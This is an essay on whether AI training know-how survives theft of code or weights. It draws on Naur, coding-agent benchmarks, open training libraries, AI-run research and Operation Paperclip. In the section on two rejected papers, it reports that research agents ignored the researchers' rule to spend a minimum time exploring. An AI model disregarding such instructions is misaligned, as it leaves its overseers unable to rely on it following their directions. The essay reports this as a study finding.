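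Take an invented case. A team's loss keeps jumping, and an engineer finds that each jump follows a batch containing documents that mostly repeat one token, such as long rows of dashes. She first lowers the learning rate, which stops the jumps but slows training. She then tries dropping every document in which a single token makes up more than half the text, but the jumps continue. With a limit of 30 percent they stop, and with a limit of 10 percent the model gets worse at reading tables. She settles on 30 percent and adds one line to the code:

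`if top_token_share(doc) > 0.3: continue`

She also adds a test that fails if a page of dashes gets through.

Someone who reads the code later learns the rule and the limit, and can guess from the test that pages of dashes once caused trouble. But the code doesn't show that a lower learning rate also worked, that a 50 percent limit failed, that a 10 percent limit did harm, or whether the model still needs the filter.

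None of this matters until he changes something, such as the tokenizer. If the new one makes every space a separate token, heavily indented code may be more than 30 percent spaces. The filter then discards much of it, and his model turns out poor at programming, even though the software reports no error and the test still passes. The engineer would probably have seen the problem as soon as he mentioned the new tokenizer. The records of her trial runs would also help him, if he had them and could pick them out from hundreds of others.

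### Naur's dead programs

In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued that the main product of programming is the programmer's understanding of the program, and that the program text is secondary. He called this understanding a theory, in a sense he took from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. Someone has a theory of an activity if she can do it and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a program can explain what each part corresponds to in the outside world, why it is written as it is, and how best to change it to meet a new need. Naur thought no set of rules could replace this last ability, because it depends on seeing that a new demand resembles something the program already does. People can't state criteria for this resemblance, just as they can't for the resemblance between two faces.

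One of his two examples was a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a computer. A second group wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different machine. They had the annotated program text, a lot of written discussion of the design, and personal advice from the compiler's authors. Even so, several of the major additions they proposed ignored facilities the compiler already had and would have ruined its structure. The authors spotted these problems instantly and suggested simple solutions within the existing design. Other programmers later took over the new compiler without the authors' guidance. After about ten years, the original structure was still visible, but haphazard additions had made it useless.

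Yet the documentation had discussed the overlooked facilities "at length". The second group had the information but did not see that it applied to their task. The Marin team had similarly read about QK-Norm without realising that its own model would need it.

Naur's other example was a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it full time for several years. They relied almost entirely on what they knew and on the annotated program text, and could not think of any further documentation that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had documentation and full guidance, but they regularly ran into difficulties that the fault-finders could easily clear up.

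Naur wrote that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. The dead program may still run and produce useful results, and its death becomes visible only when somebody needs to change it. He called rebuilding the theory from documentation alone "strictly impossible", but then made the weaker, more believable claim that the attempt is difficult and time-consuming, and liable to produce a theory that differs from the original. He usually advised discarding the old program text and letting the new team solve the problem afresh.

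A thief might need only the code, without its programmers' understanding of it. If he has similar machines and wants a similar model, he can run the code as it is. Naur's argument applies only when he wants to improve the model or move it to other hardware, but he may want to do so within months because the field changes so quickly.

Naur's evidence is also thin. Both examples are anecdotes, from his own experience or from people who had worked on the programs. He complained that nobody had tested programming methods in controlled experiments, but he offered none to support his own view.

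### Outsiders who managed without the authors

Naur's compiler is partly a counterexample. Programmers who lacked its theory kept modifying it for years. Naur complains about the quality of their additions but does not say the compiler stopped working.

Outside researchers had clearer success with OpenAI's PPO code. They switched on and off the details missing from the paper to find how much of PPO's performance depended on them, and may have ended up understanding the code better than its authors did. But this took hundreds of training runs. A thief could test stolen training code the same way on small models, but would have to pay for full-size runs to test details that matter only at full size.

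Starting afresh, as Naur advised, can be much harder if the new program has to match the old one. *ProgramBench* (Yang, Lieret and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents 200 working programs and their user documentation, but no source code or internet access. The agents could run the originals and had to write programs that behaved the same way. None of the nine models tested reproduced any program completely. The best, Claude Opus 4.7, passed at least 95 percent of the tests on 3 percent of the programs, at an average cost of under $4 per attempt. Small command-line tools were easier to copy than large systems such as the video software FFmpeg.

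Stronger models have appeared since May 2026, so these scores probably understate what agents can do now. The scores still suggest that a copy of the source saves a lot of work. The median program in the set was nearly eight years old and had 22 contributors, who had presumably dealt with many unusual cases that an outsider would not think to try.

### Can coding agents recover unwritten conventions?

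A coding agent is a language model that can search files, edit code and run programs. When it starts work on an unfamiliar code repository, it is in much the same position as someone who has stolen one, because both have the code but cannot ask the people who wrote it.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAXIS*, studied what such an agent misses. In their main benchmark, agents must write missing functions for real projects, many of them in AI fields such as reinforcement learning and model optimization. An agent using DeepSeek's V3.2 model solved 19 percent of the tasks. When the researchers gave it all the existing code that a correct answer relied on, its score rose to only roughly 23 percent.

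One failure involved a search tool that converts questions and stored passages into lists of numbers and looks for the closest match. The project put every question into a fixed template before converting it, so the passages needed the same template, but the agent converted them without it. The agent also failed to register a component where other parts of the project would look for it. Its program ran without errors but failed every test, and its reasoning showed no sign that it suspected anything was missing.

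Under the PRAXIS method, the agent practises on functions that already exist. The software deletes the body of a function and leaves its name, inputs and description. The agent writes a replacement, and the software runs both versions on the same inputs. If the outputs differ, the agent sees the differences and revises its version, for up to three rounds. If its version still doesn't match, the agent can read the original. It then writes notes on the conventions it had missed. Each note includes when it applies, the evidence for it and a confidence score. The software attaches the notes to the relevant functions and to related ones, and displays them whenever the agent opens that code. The researchers tested the agent on separate functions, whose original versions they hid.

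The table gives the percentage of tasks solved, using two agent programs, OpenHands and SWE-Agent.

| Agent program and model | Without PRAXIS | With PRAXIS |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands, GPT-5.5 | 16 | 43 |
| OpenHands, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19 | 32 |
| SWE-Agent, DeepSeek-V3.2 | 26 | 35 |
| OpenHands, Qwen3.6-Plus | 26 | 27 |

The gains are uneven. Qwen's model hardly improved, while GPT-5.5 started surprisingly low, so some of its gain may have come from something other than conventions. Practice seems to have helped more than reading. The DeepSeek agent solved 32 percent of the tasks with notes from practice and 27 percent with notes taken straight from the source code. The percentages imply a benchmark of 131 tasks, so the difference is only six tasks. The agents still failed most of the tasks in every version.

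Two engineers sorted a sample of 75 notes. About a third recorded rules specific to the project, such as how it calculates rewards. Most of the others described how to use its interfaces, what it assumes about inputs and outputs, or how it handles errors. The engineers rated the notes 4.3 out of 5 for truthfulness on average.

Jiang and colleagues write that such knowledge "exists only in developers' minds", but in their own results the agent recovered some of it from the repository. Shaw (2026), in *Correctness, confidence, and context*, calls context implicit if somebody could in principle infer it from other information, and tacit if it is undocumented and often not consciously articulated. The search template was implicit, because the code that handled the questions already used it. This method would not recover the engineer's failed trial with a limit of 50 percent, because no function's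 output depends on it.

PRAXIS uses the original functions as its answer key, and a thief who has the repository has those functions too. A laboratory therefore has less reason to hope that its unwritten conventions will protect stolen code.

Conventions are not the only obstacle. Balepur, Tomlinson and Schnabel (2026), in *Code Understanding is a Bottleneck for Coding Agents*, tested agents on artificial programs with no history to uncover. The agents were almost perfect at tasks they could script, such as finding the functions to edit among 200 that needed no change. They did much worse when they had to move the logic shared by two classes (bundles of related functions) into one place while preserving the differences, and their accuracy fell as the code grew longer. They seemed to rely too much on names and had trouble separating out single-line differences, and a fix often changes only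 one line. Shaw reports a similar limit in several papers from a 2026 software architecture conference. AI tools largely recovered how a system's modules fitted together, but not the abstractions that had led its designers to that structure.

### Code depends on its surroundings

Even well-documented code can fail in a new setting. Shaw recalls a team that reported in 1995 on building a system from components designed for reuse. Several components had been written as if each controlled the main event loop, the part of a program that decides what runs next. Their programmers had documented them in good faith, without realising that this would matter to anyone else. She also describes a system for measuring semiconductor wafers in which other users had come to depend on data meant for internal use. Fixing a bug made the results wrong for users who had already compensated for it. Data can do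 as much damage as code. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike distributed a flawed configuration file that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, although its last code release had run without trouble for months.

Training code has many such ties. Engineers choose batch sizes that fit the memory of their chips, and may write the fastest routines for one type of chip. A recovery script sends commands to the software that manages a particular cluster. Data filters are written for particular kinds of documents and a particular tokenizer. Developers also use scores from their own evaluation systems to decide which changes to keep. SmolLM3's bad seeds did not show in the loss, so a thief who took the training code but not the tests could have a similar fault and never notice. These ties matter less if the thief and the original developer use the same chips and public training software.

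### Easier to keep and easier to copy

Putting know-how into code protects a company against forgetting it. If the engineer who wrote the filter leaves, the filter keeps working, and her test will stop a colleague from removing it by accident. But a thief can also use the filter without her help. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that researchers' code is spread across developers' hard drives and documentation and collaboration tools, whereas a company can keep model weights on central servers. They add that stolen weights give a thief a working model at once, while a stolen training method could improve several generations of his own models if he can adapt it.

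Coding agents give companies a new reason to write down what their engineers know. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) answers Naur directly, arguing that because agents retain nothing between sessions, a program's theory must be recorded outside them, mainly in the code. *A Literate Programming Environment for Human and Machine Agents* (2026) also holds that text can convey a program's theory, and that well-written ordinary language does so very well. A laboratory that took this advice would have its engineer write a comment explaining why the limit is 30 percent, what happened at 50 and 10, and which tokenizer she used. The comment would reduce mistakes by the laboratory's agents and by those of anyone who stole the code.

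## Are open tools and published practice shrinking the tacit part?

An engineer who finds a fix can explain it in a comment, and a colleague can later build it into software that other laboratories download. Similarly, technicians used to run PCR by hand before machines automated it. If enough of the skill of training AI models is built into shared software, a rival will need fewer experienced people, even if the leading laboratories guard their files well.

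### Splitting a model across many chips

Large models don't fit in the memory of one GPU, so engineers divide them among several. In 2018 they could use frameworks such as GPipe and Mesh-TensorFlow, but they had to rewrite the model and rely on compilers that were still under development. *Megatron-LM* (Shoeybi, Patwary and colleagues, 2019), from the chip company NVIDIA, described a simpler method that needed only a few additions to an existing program.

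The method depends on how the engineer splits two matrices. In one part of each transformer layer, the software multiplies the input X by a matrix A, applies a function called GeLU to each result, and multiplies the output by a second matrix. GeLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns large negative numbers almost to zero. Suppose two GPUs share the work and each takes half the rows of A. Each GPU then computes only part of the sum for each result, so they must add their parts before applying GeLU. If the parts are 3 and −3, the correct answer is GeLU(0), which is 0, but applying GeLU to each part and then adding gives about 2.99.

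If each GPU instead takes half the columns of A, it fully computes half of the results. It can then apply GeLU straight away and multiply by the matching rows of the second matrix, so the GPUs combine their work only once, at the end. Shoeybi's team divided the attention calculation in a similar way. They trained a model with 8.3 billion parameters on 512 GPUs, with a speed per chip of 76 percent of what a single GPU reached, and released their code.

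A reader of that paper still had to understand which matrix to cut in which direction. With TorchTitan, a free training system built mainly by engineers at Meta, the user instead enters a number in a settings file. Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) explain in *TorchTitan* that they kept the code that divides a model separate from the code that defines it, so users don't have to change the model. By default, the system also spreads the weights over all available GPUs.

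TorchTitan also handles the random seeds when it creates a divided model. The Megatron-LM paper had an appendix on random numbers in divided models, yet six years later Hugging Face's engineers lost a trillion tokens of SmolLM3's training to badly chosen seeds. A correct default protects even people who would never find a published warning or realise that it applied to them, though a faulty default would harm just as many.

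TorchTitan can divide the work by training examples, by the matrices within a layer, by groups of layers, and by stretches of a long text. Users still have to choose a combination, and the best one depends on the model and the cluster. In the team's tests, its optimisations sped up training by 65 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model on 128 GPUs, but by only 13 percent for a 70-billion-parameter model on 256. The team published recipes and advice from its own experience, which a newcomer can follow for a model like Llama 3.1 on similar chips, but someone with a different design has more to work out.

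### New designs need new skills

Much of that advice assumes that the model uses every weight for every token, which isn't true of a mixture-of-experts model. DeepSeek-V3 has 685 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion of them for each token, according to *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), NVIDIA's report on the successor to its 2019 software. Splitting the experts' matrices the old way would leave each GPU with pieces too small to process efficiently, so engineers put whole experts on different GPUs and send each token to the experts selected for it.

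All this sending creates a new problem. If a GPU holds T tokens, each token goes to K experts and h numbers represent each token, the GPU sends about

T × K × h × (G − 1)/G

numbers, where G is the number of GPUs that share the experts. Going from 8 GPUs to 64 raises the last term from 7/8 to 63/64, so the total grows by only an eighth. But if each machine holds eight GPUs, the traffic used to stay inside one machine and most of it now has to leave, over links with roughly a tenth of the capacity. In a model like DeepSeek-V3, this can take up to 60 percent of the training time if nobody optimises it.

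DeepSeek wrote a library called DeepEP to speed up this traffic, and released it in 2025 with other infrastructure code. Within about a year, by March 2026, NVIDIA had made DeepEP an option in its own library, so DeepSeek's competitors could switch to it by changing a setting, without changing how the experts do their calculations.

Other difficulties are harder to package in a tool because solving one makes another worse. For example, a larger batch uses the chips more efficiently but needs more memory and communication. NVIDIA's engineers therefore wrote a step-by-step procedure for finding good settings, with a case study of tuning DeepSeek-V3 on two generations of chips. Their report is more than 80 pages long, whereas the central trick of 2019 took a few lines of code. Length is a crude measure, but engineers working on the newest designs don't seem to have less to learn than their predecessors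 did in 2019.

The same is happening in reinforcement learning. The model alternates between writing answers, which vary greatly in length, and learning from them, often with separate software for each step. After an update, the training software has to send the new weights to the software that writes the answers. NVIDIA's library now connects to popular reinforcement learning frameworks and helps with these transfers. *DAPO* also provides the code for its improved version of DeepSeek's method.

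People who use a library still have to decide which problems a model should practise on and check whether the model can fool the program that scores its answers. This is part of building a reinforcement learning environment, which is the set of tasks, tools and scoring rules that a model trains with. Anyone can copy *DAPO*'s code for replacing questions that are too easy or too hard, but they still need a supply of suitable questions.

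### New know-how replaces the old

Small teams can do more than they once could. Meta's engineers had to keep restarting OPT-175B's training by hand, while the Marin team trained its 32-billion-parameter model around other projects. But Marin's model was much smaller, and the team had better chips and could draw on the published experience of earlier teams, so the comparison can't show how much of the improvement came from better tools.

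In *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (2026), Collins and the computer scientist Simon Thorne argue that relational tacit knowledge does become explicit over time, as the laser builders' need for short wires did once people understood inductance. They add that new tacit knowledge keeps arriving as scientists try new things. An observer who follows one technique sees its tacit knowledge become explicit and may wrongly conclude that the whole field is running out of it.

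The history of model splitting fits this account well. But Collins and Thorne don't measure whether new know-how arrives faster than the old becomes explicit, so their argument doesn't show whether the total amount of tacit knowledge is shrinking. For a rival, the total may matter less than what it wants to build. A company content with a model like those of two years ago can download most of what it needs. A company trying to match the newest models also needs the know-how that nobody has yet built into a tool.

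The size of the tests also limits what they can show about public tools. Liang and colleagues tested TorchTitan on 8 to 512 GPUs, while Meta trained the largest Llama 3.1 model on 16,000. TorchTitan includes a tool for finding out why a job crashed or got stuck, but a test on 512 GPUs can't show how often users will need it on a cluster about 30 times larger.

Companies that publish tools also have different interests from companies that sell access to models. NVIDIA sells more chips if more people can train large models, so it has a reason to explain how. In 2019 its researchers published their learning rate, batch size, warmup and starting weights, and named the sources of their training text. A company that sells access to a model gains less from helping competitors build a similar one.

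Outsiders may learn little about a method even when a company advertises it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI announced that its model GPT-5.6 Sol had helped post-train a smaller model, Luna, and had saved researchers several weeks. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that the 81-page system card, a document describing the model and its safety tests, doesn't mention this contribution. This case doesn't establish that laboratories in general have become more secretive since 2019, because a system card has a different purpose from a research paper, and NVIDIA and OpenAI are in different businesses.

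### What AI systems can already do

Libraries preserve fixes that somebody has already found. An AI agent might also find new ones, and a small team could then pay to use an agent in place of some of the experience it lacks. The most striking figures come from Anthropic, which has an interest in them. *When AI builds itself* reports that the company gave each of its new models some code that trains a small AI model and asked it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

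Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the original code left, and cautions against reading it as a speed-up of real training. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. The task also suits an agent unusually well, because an agent that doesn't already know the tricks can look for them by timing each attempt and trying again.

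Trial and error also worked on a real fault at Anthropic, where a routine upgrade had started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude access to the cluster and a little text about the problem, and Claude tested one setting at a time until it found an obscure debugging flag that caused the crashes. This took about two hours, and Anthropic says such work would normally take two or three days. This is a single example that the company chose to publish. But in this case a fast, methodical search replaced the kind of memory that Hugging Face's engineers had relied on when they recognised a fault in their data loader from a similar earlier bug.

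AI agents have also become good at rerunning other people's work. In the CORE-Bench test, they are given the code and data behind a published paper and must reproduce the paper's results. According to Anthropic, AI systems succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. A thief with a laboratory's code and data would have a similar task, though on a much larger scale and with no published answer to check against.

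### Two papers that the experts rejected

Kirgis and colleagues tested what agents do when nobody supplies a score to improve. They took the research questions from two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model for tabular data is given data unlike its training examples. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for running costs, and access to GPUs and the web. The researchers who wrote the two papers then reviewed the results as they would a submission to a leading conference.

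The engineering went better than most of the researchers' colleagues had expected. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and repaired almost everything that broke, including four rented machines that kept crashing because a system directory was missing. Nine of eleven colleagues had predicted that the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The researchers had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents. They also extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing.

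The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible hypotheses, similar to those the human authors had first tried, but dropped them after small, weak tests. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents spent less than half the money available to run them. The Glasgow physicists had a similar weakness until their Russian visitor taught them to keep adjusting a set-up for days.

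Written advice did not fix this. The researchers had told the agents to spend a minimum time exploring, but the agents ignored the rule. Another AI system reviewed the drafts and found many of the faults that the experts later found, but it listed the serious ones among many minor ones. The agents couldn't tell which criticisms mattered, and they usually responded by adding caveats to their claims instead of redesigning the experiments.

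Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI system had written them. The authors might also have favoured their own approach to the question. Repeating one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software gave a similar result, so the failure probably didn't come from one model or one set of tools. The researchers plan to test newer models.

Anthropic found a similar weakness in its own models. It picked 129 moments from real work sessions in which a researcher had taken a wrong turn, and asked models, including Mythos Preview, what they would have done next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64 percent of the time. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions about 20 percent of the time. On these figures, about two-thirds of a researcher's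 choices would have to be wrong turns before it preferred the model's suggestions more often than not.

How much this matters depends on how much of AI progress needs such judgement. Anthropic argues that most progress is incremental, with developers making something larger, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If so, agents can already do much of the work. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of the work at leading laboratories is open-ended research and how much is improving scores on a fixed metric.

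### Can a model learn what experts only say aloud?

Collins and Thorne suggest why language models might lack this judgement. They draw on a study in which Collins sent gravitational-wave physicists a physics professor's paper attacking the standard design of their detectors. One physicist called it "professionally done", but the physicists decided not to follow it up, partly because they had never heard of the author or the journal and thought that attacks on relativity had had their day. Collins and Thorne argue that language models can't join the conversations in which physicists learn to make such decisions.

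A model might pick up similar rules from the written record by noticing which journals physicists ignore. But Collins and Thorne object that it would reject all radical new ideas, because nobody has written much about them yet. The equivalent skill in an AI laboratory might be knowing which surprising result from a small training run is worth testing in a larger one.

Collins and Thorne go further and claim that models seem to become cleverer mainly because people write more down. In 2023, ChatGPT failed an altered version of a well-known puzzle about choosing between three doors. Later models solved it, which they attribute to what people had written in the meantime or to corrections developers had added by hand. That may be true of a famous puzzle, but it is a poor explanation for Anthropic's training-code task, in which the model runs its own experiments and learns from the timings.

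The closed group is also less of a barrier to a laboratory's own models, because an employer can give them access to its emails and text messages. Collins and Thorne treat these as part of the conversation among people who already know each other. They accept that developers could add speech, and even imagine placing a model in a community of physicists. They think the model would still lack a general apprenticeship in physics, as Collins does after 45 years among gravitational-wave researchers. An AI laboratory could test whether access to its internal discussions helps by giving them to one agent, giving another only the published papers, and comparing the experiments they propose.

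Models may also learn judgement from people's decisions, even if nobody has explained the reasons. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, collected 317 million human judgements of texts, including project owners' decisions on code and conferences' decisions on papers. They tried to predict the decisions using automatic checks and written criteria, both alone and together with a model trained directly on the texts and decisions. The checks and criteria alone captured at least 85 percent of the shared judgement the researchers could measure in fields such as code and mathematics, and between 61 and 85 percent in a group of fields that included peer review.

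The trained models therefore learned something that was left out of the written criteria. Spangher and colleagues don't claim that it is tacit knowledge in Collins's sense, and predicting which papers a conference will accept is much easier than deciding what to investigate. But the gap grew when more people took part in a judgement, as Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge would suggest. Even then, a model could learn part of what was missing from the criteria.

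Philosophers disagree about what to call such learning. Chuma and colleagues describe a 2025 argument by Budding that language models can have tacit knowledge if their internal structure guides what they do without the knowledge being stated. They also cite research in which software developers who used AI help to learn an unfamiliar library understood it less well than developers who had no such help. If researchers rely on models in the same way, fewer people may have the skill themselves.

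For a laboratory with secrets to protect, where the knowledge is stored matters more than what it is called. If the laboratory trained a model on records of which experiments its senior researchers approved and which they stopped, the model might learn some of their judgement, including parts they had never put into words. A thief who stole the weights could not read that judgement in them, but could run the model and use it to choose experiments.

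## What did recruited German scientists bring that captured documents did not?

When Germany surrendered in May 1945, the Allies took control of the country and could copy any file, remove any machine and question almost anyone they found. The Soviet bomb designers had worked from Klaus Fuchs's papers with nobody from Los Alamos to ask, but in Germany the Allies copied documents and recruited the people who had written them at the same time, in fields from rockets to toy-making.

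### Three billion pages

The United States put much of its effort into copying. Engineers lent to the government by American companies toured German factories and institutes for two or three months, in uniform and with a nominal rank equal to colonel. They could question the staff and copy any paperwork, and they had to write reports when they got home. President Truman had ordered the government to publish what it learned, so any firm, American or foreign, could buy the reports.

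*Science, Technology, and Know-How*, a 2014 thesis by the historian O'Reagan, compares the American, British and French programmes. O'Reagan later turned it into a book, *Taking Nazi Technology*, and writes in an article about the book that the American programme screened about 3 billion pages and selected tens of millions for processing.

Industry could use little of this material. In February 1946 the head of one British processing unit estimated that perhaps 5 percent of the documents in a batch had real value to industry. The titles did not show which ones, so an expert had to evaluate the documents. Many investigators wrote only a few unhelpful lines or no report at all. The manager of an American machine tool association complained that engineers left Germany with much to report but had great difficulty putting it into words. He wanted to send an advertising copywriter to help them,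 but this does not seem to have solved the problem. One electrical company was unimpressed by the reports on German machines but still wanted to send its mechanics to see the machines, because a mechanic can often learn more from a machine than from photographs of it.

These complaints suggest that much of the knowledge was tacit, but there are more ordinary explanations. Many reels of microfilm went unread because they had no index (Cassidy, 2019, *Technological reparations in the aftermath of World War II*). By 1947 an American committee was complaining of "hundreds of tons of undigested data" in Germany, France, England and Japan, according to Malone's *Book Review* of *Taking Nazi Technology*.

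German methods were also often no better than American ones. The trade journal *American Machinist* judged that fewer than one report in ten contained data useful to American industry. A survey of German aircraft factories found machine tools very similar to American models, some of them copies. Even a complete description of an inferior process is useless to a manufacturer, so his disappointment doesn't show whether the description left out tacit knowledge.

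### Ten billion dollars or very little?

The Soviet foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, accused the United States and Britain of taking about $10 billion in hidden reparations through German patents and industrial knowledge. The historian John Gimbel revived this estimate in his 1990 book *Science, Technology, and Reparations* and called it "probably not far from the mark". The American agency that coordinated the investigations in Germany had also claimed a gain of billions of dollars, perhaps a thousand times the project's cost, though it had an interest in justifying its own work.

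O'Reagan objects that such totals often add up what German firms had spent on research. If an American investigator copies the records of experiments that cost a million marks, his company gains nothing until somebody there understands the records and puts them to use, and the German firm still knows everything it knew before. West Germany's rapid recovery in the 1950s fits this argument, since the copying had not stripped its industry of know-how.

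The objection is sound, but it doesn't show that the documents were worth little. Gimbel quoted a Dow Chemical expert who thought American industry could profit from the German information and said that American technicians naturally tended to disparage it. Some of them had a motive to do so. At an exhibition of German food technology in Atlantic City, a man with ties to the American can companies told visitors that American cans would always be cheaper.

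Other benefits are hard to value. The American Smelting and Refining Company developed a product with a process unrelated to the German one, but said that the German example gave it the confidence to start. After the oil embargo of the 1970s, researchers at Texas A&M University went back to captured files on making fuel from coal. Many of the people who wrote those files must have retired by then.

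British officials came to doubt that published reports could help whole industries, and began arranging longer visits to Germany for individual firms. They also recruited Germans, but in small numbers. The chemical industry received 93, including four for dyestuffs, and the car industry received eight, partly because trade unions opposed hiring Germans for the shop floor. France sent students to train in German institutes and brought German experts to visit French companies, a policy that Cassidy calls "exploitation in place".

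### The people who built the V-2

The Allies competed hardest for the engineers of the V-2, the first long-range ballistic missile, which had a range of more than 200 miles. Wernher von Braun's team had developed it at Peenemünde on the Baltic coast. After British bombers attacked the site, the Germans moved much of production into the tunnels of the Mittelwerk factory near Nordhausen, where prisoners from the Dora concentration camp were forced to work. Thousands of them died of exhaustion or were killed by SS guards.

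*Serving Two Dictators* (Mick, 2010) reports that leading rocket specialists regularly visited the tunnels and saw the prisoners' suffering. Walter Dornberger, who ran the army's rocket programme, and Arthur Rudolph, a leading member of the team, had explicitly requested prisoner labour. The Allies wanted these specialists and had no intention of punishing them for using slave labour. Rudolph went to the United States with von Braun and later managed the Saturn V rocket programme. The Americans also took in physicians who had experimented on prisoners. O'Reagan judges that American policymakers pushed aside any moral qualms in their race with the Soviet Union.

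Three countries put V-2 engineers to work.

| Country | Rocket specialists | First flights | How long they stayed useful |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | About 120 from von Braun's team | V-2 in April 1946, Redstone missile in August 1953 | More than 20 years, up to the Saturn V |
| Soviet Union | Several hundred | V-2 in October 1947, R-1 copy in October 1948 | Mainly 1945 to 1947 |
| France | A smaller group | Véronique research rocket in the early 1950s | Into the 1970s for at least one engineer |

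The American recruitment programme, Operation Paperclip, brought in more than 1,600 German specialists of all kinds by 1959. Von Braun's group came largely intact, but it had little new to build at first. The United States wanted to learn what the Germans knew but had not yet decided what rockets to develop. According to Mick, the Germans working on rockets for the Soviet Union in 1946 had better conditions, and their leader, Helmut Gröttrup, had more influence over his work than von Braun did. The army moved von Braun's group to Huntsville, Alabama, in 1950, where it developed the Redstone missile and later, for NASA, the Saturn V that took astronauts to the moon. *Taking Nazi Technology* concludes that von Braun's part in the Saturn V "seems to have been crucial".

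The French group included the engine designer Karl-Heinz Bringer, who worked on the engine for Véronique and later on the Viking engine for Ariane, the European launcher that first flew in 1979. Like von Braun, he kept designing new rockets long after the V-2 was obsolete.

### Deported in one night

The Soviet Union first put its German recruits to work in Germany. Gröttrup led hundreds of people whose main job was to produce a full set of V-2 drawings and restart production, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *The Rest of the Rocket Scientists*. By October 1946, more than 700 Soviet specialists were working there alongside at least 5,000 Germans. For over a year, the Soviet engineers could watch, ask questions and build missiles with people who had done it before.

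On the night of 21 to 22 October 1946, Soviet troops rounded up about 2,300 German experts in various fields and put them and their families on trains to the Soviet Union. Mick puts the total taken between 1945 and 1947 at around 3,000. The authorities settled leading rocket specialists on Gorodomlia, an island in a lake northwest of Moscow, and isolated them from Soviet life as far as possible. The Germans helped to reconstruct the V-2 and proposed new designs, but the authorities allowed only Soviet engineers to make the rockets.

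The deported specialists gradually learned that good ideas could lengthen their captivity. At first many worked hard because they hoped to earn their way home, but when they finished their projects, the authorities paid them extra and set new tasks. Some on Gorodomlia began to hold back their work as early as 1947 and 1948. After 1949 most of the experts in the country did what the authorities required but stopped offering new ideas. The authorities could force an engineer to come to the laboratory and could check whether he finished a drawing, but they could not tell which ideas he was keeping to himself. By 1958 most of the specialists had gone home.

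The isolation also limited what Soviet engineers could learn by working beside the Germans after 1946, though they may not have needed much more help by then. The most-cited Soviet memoir of the space programme claims that Soviet specialists had mastered the fundamentals of practical rocket technology by 1947, as War on the Rocks reports. Soviet memoirs barely mention the Germans, and memoirists had an obvious reason to play down foreign help. But the decision to keep the Germans out of rocket-building suggests that the Soviet leadership thought its own engineers could build rockets without them.

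### Hardware, money and engineers at home

Soviet engineers had captured V-2 hardware and worked with experienced Germans in Germany for more than a year, but they did not fly their copy, the R-1, until more than three years after they started work there. Either copying a rocket takes much more than experienced advice, or the advice suffered because the Americans had taken the leading members of the Peenemünde team. Setting up production in Soviet factories also took time, even though the engineers knew exactly what they wanted to make.

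No country tried to copy the V-2 from documents alone. The United States shipped home parts for about 100 missiles and recovered some 14 tons of documents that von Braun's team had hidden in a mine. The Soviet Union got less of the archive, which is one reason Gröttrup's team had to redraw the missile. In September 1946 the Soviet government also ordered hardware removed from German arms factories, according to RussianSpaceWeb's *German A-4 team in Moscow*. So part of what the Germans gave the Soviet Union was codified knowledge that they remembered or could work out from the parts, and a full set of papers might have replaced it.

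Both countries also had rocket engineers of their own. Sergei Korolev, who led the development of the R-1, had worked on rockets since the early 1930s. His team later built a much larger missile and used it to launch Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957. Von Braun's team launched the first American satellite almost four months later. The Soviet Union had sidelined its recruited Germans and still launched first, which suggests that they were not essential for advanced rockets. American engineers also developed Atlas, their first intercontinental missile, without relying on von Braun's group.

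Money and political priority explain some of these results. The Soviet leadership saw the military potential of rockets early and put vast resources into them, while the United States spent heavily on the moon programme in the 1960s. Von Braun might have achieved much less on his 1946 budget, and Gröttrup might have achieved more if the Soviet Union had let him build his designs.

The evidence best supports the narrow conclusion that experienced Germans helped Soviet engineers master an existing rocket quickly, and that the engineers could take over after a year or two. The Germans who stayed useful for decades did so by creating new designs, which no document captured in 1945 could have contained.

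### A seven-page letter about wings

George Schairer, an aerodynamicist at Boeing, went to Germany in the spring of 1945 with an American scientific mission. At a hidden aeronautics laboratory near Brunswick, he found wind tunnel data on swept-back wings. Boeing was already designing a jet bomber, but with straight wings.

A wing near the speed of sound meets a sharp rise in drag, because the air speeds up as it passes over the wing and becomes supersonic in places. Sweeping the wing back delays this. In the simplest theory, only the part of the airflow at right angles to the wing's leading edge matters, and its speed is

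V cos Λ,

where V is the aircraft's speed and Λ is the angle of sweep. Schairer sent Boeing a calculation for a wing with 29 degrees of sweep, according to the U.S. Centennial of Flight Commission. The cosine of 29 degrees is about 0.87, so the wing would behave roughly as if it were flying 13 percent slower. If a straight wing ran into trouble at 500 miles an hour, the swept one could in theory reach about 570. Real wings gain less, partly because the air near the fuselage doesn't follow the simple rule.

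The swept-wing idea can be explained in a sentence and a drawing, and Schairer's letter to his colleagues was seven pages long. Boeing's engineers tested swept wings in the company's new high-speed wind tunnel and redesigned the bomber without having to hire the German researchers or send a team to work beside them for months. The resulting B-47 first flew in December 1947, and Boeing describes every large jet aircraft today as its descendant.

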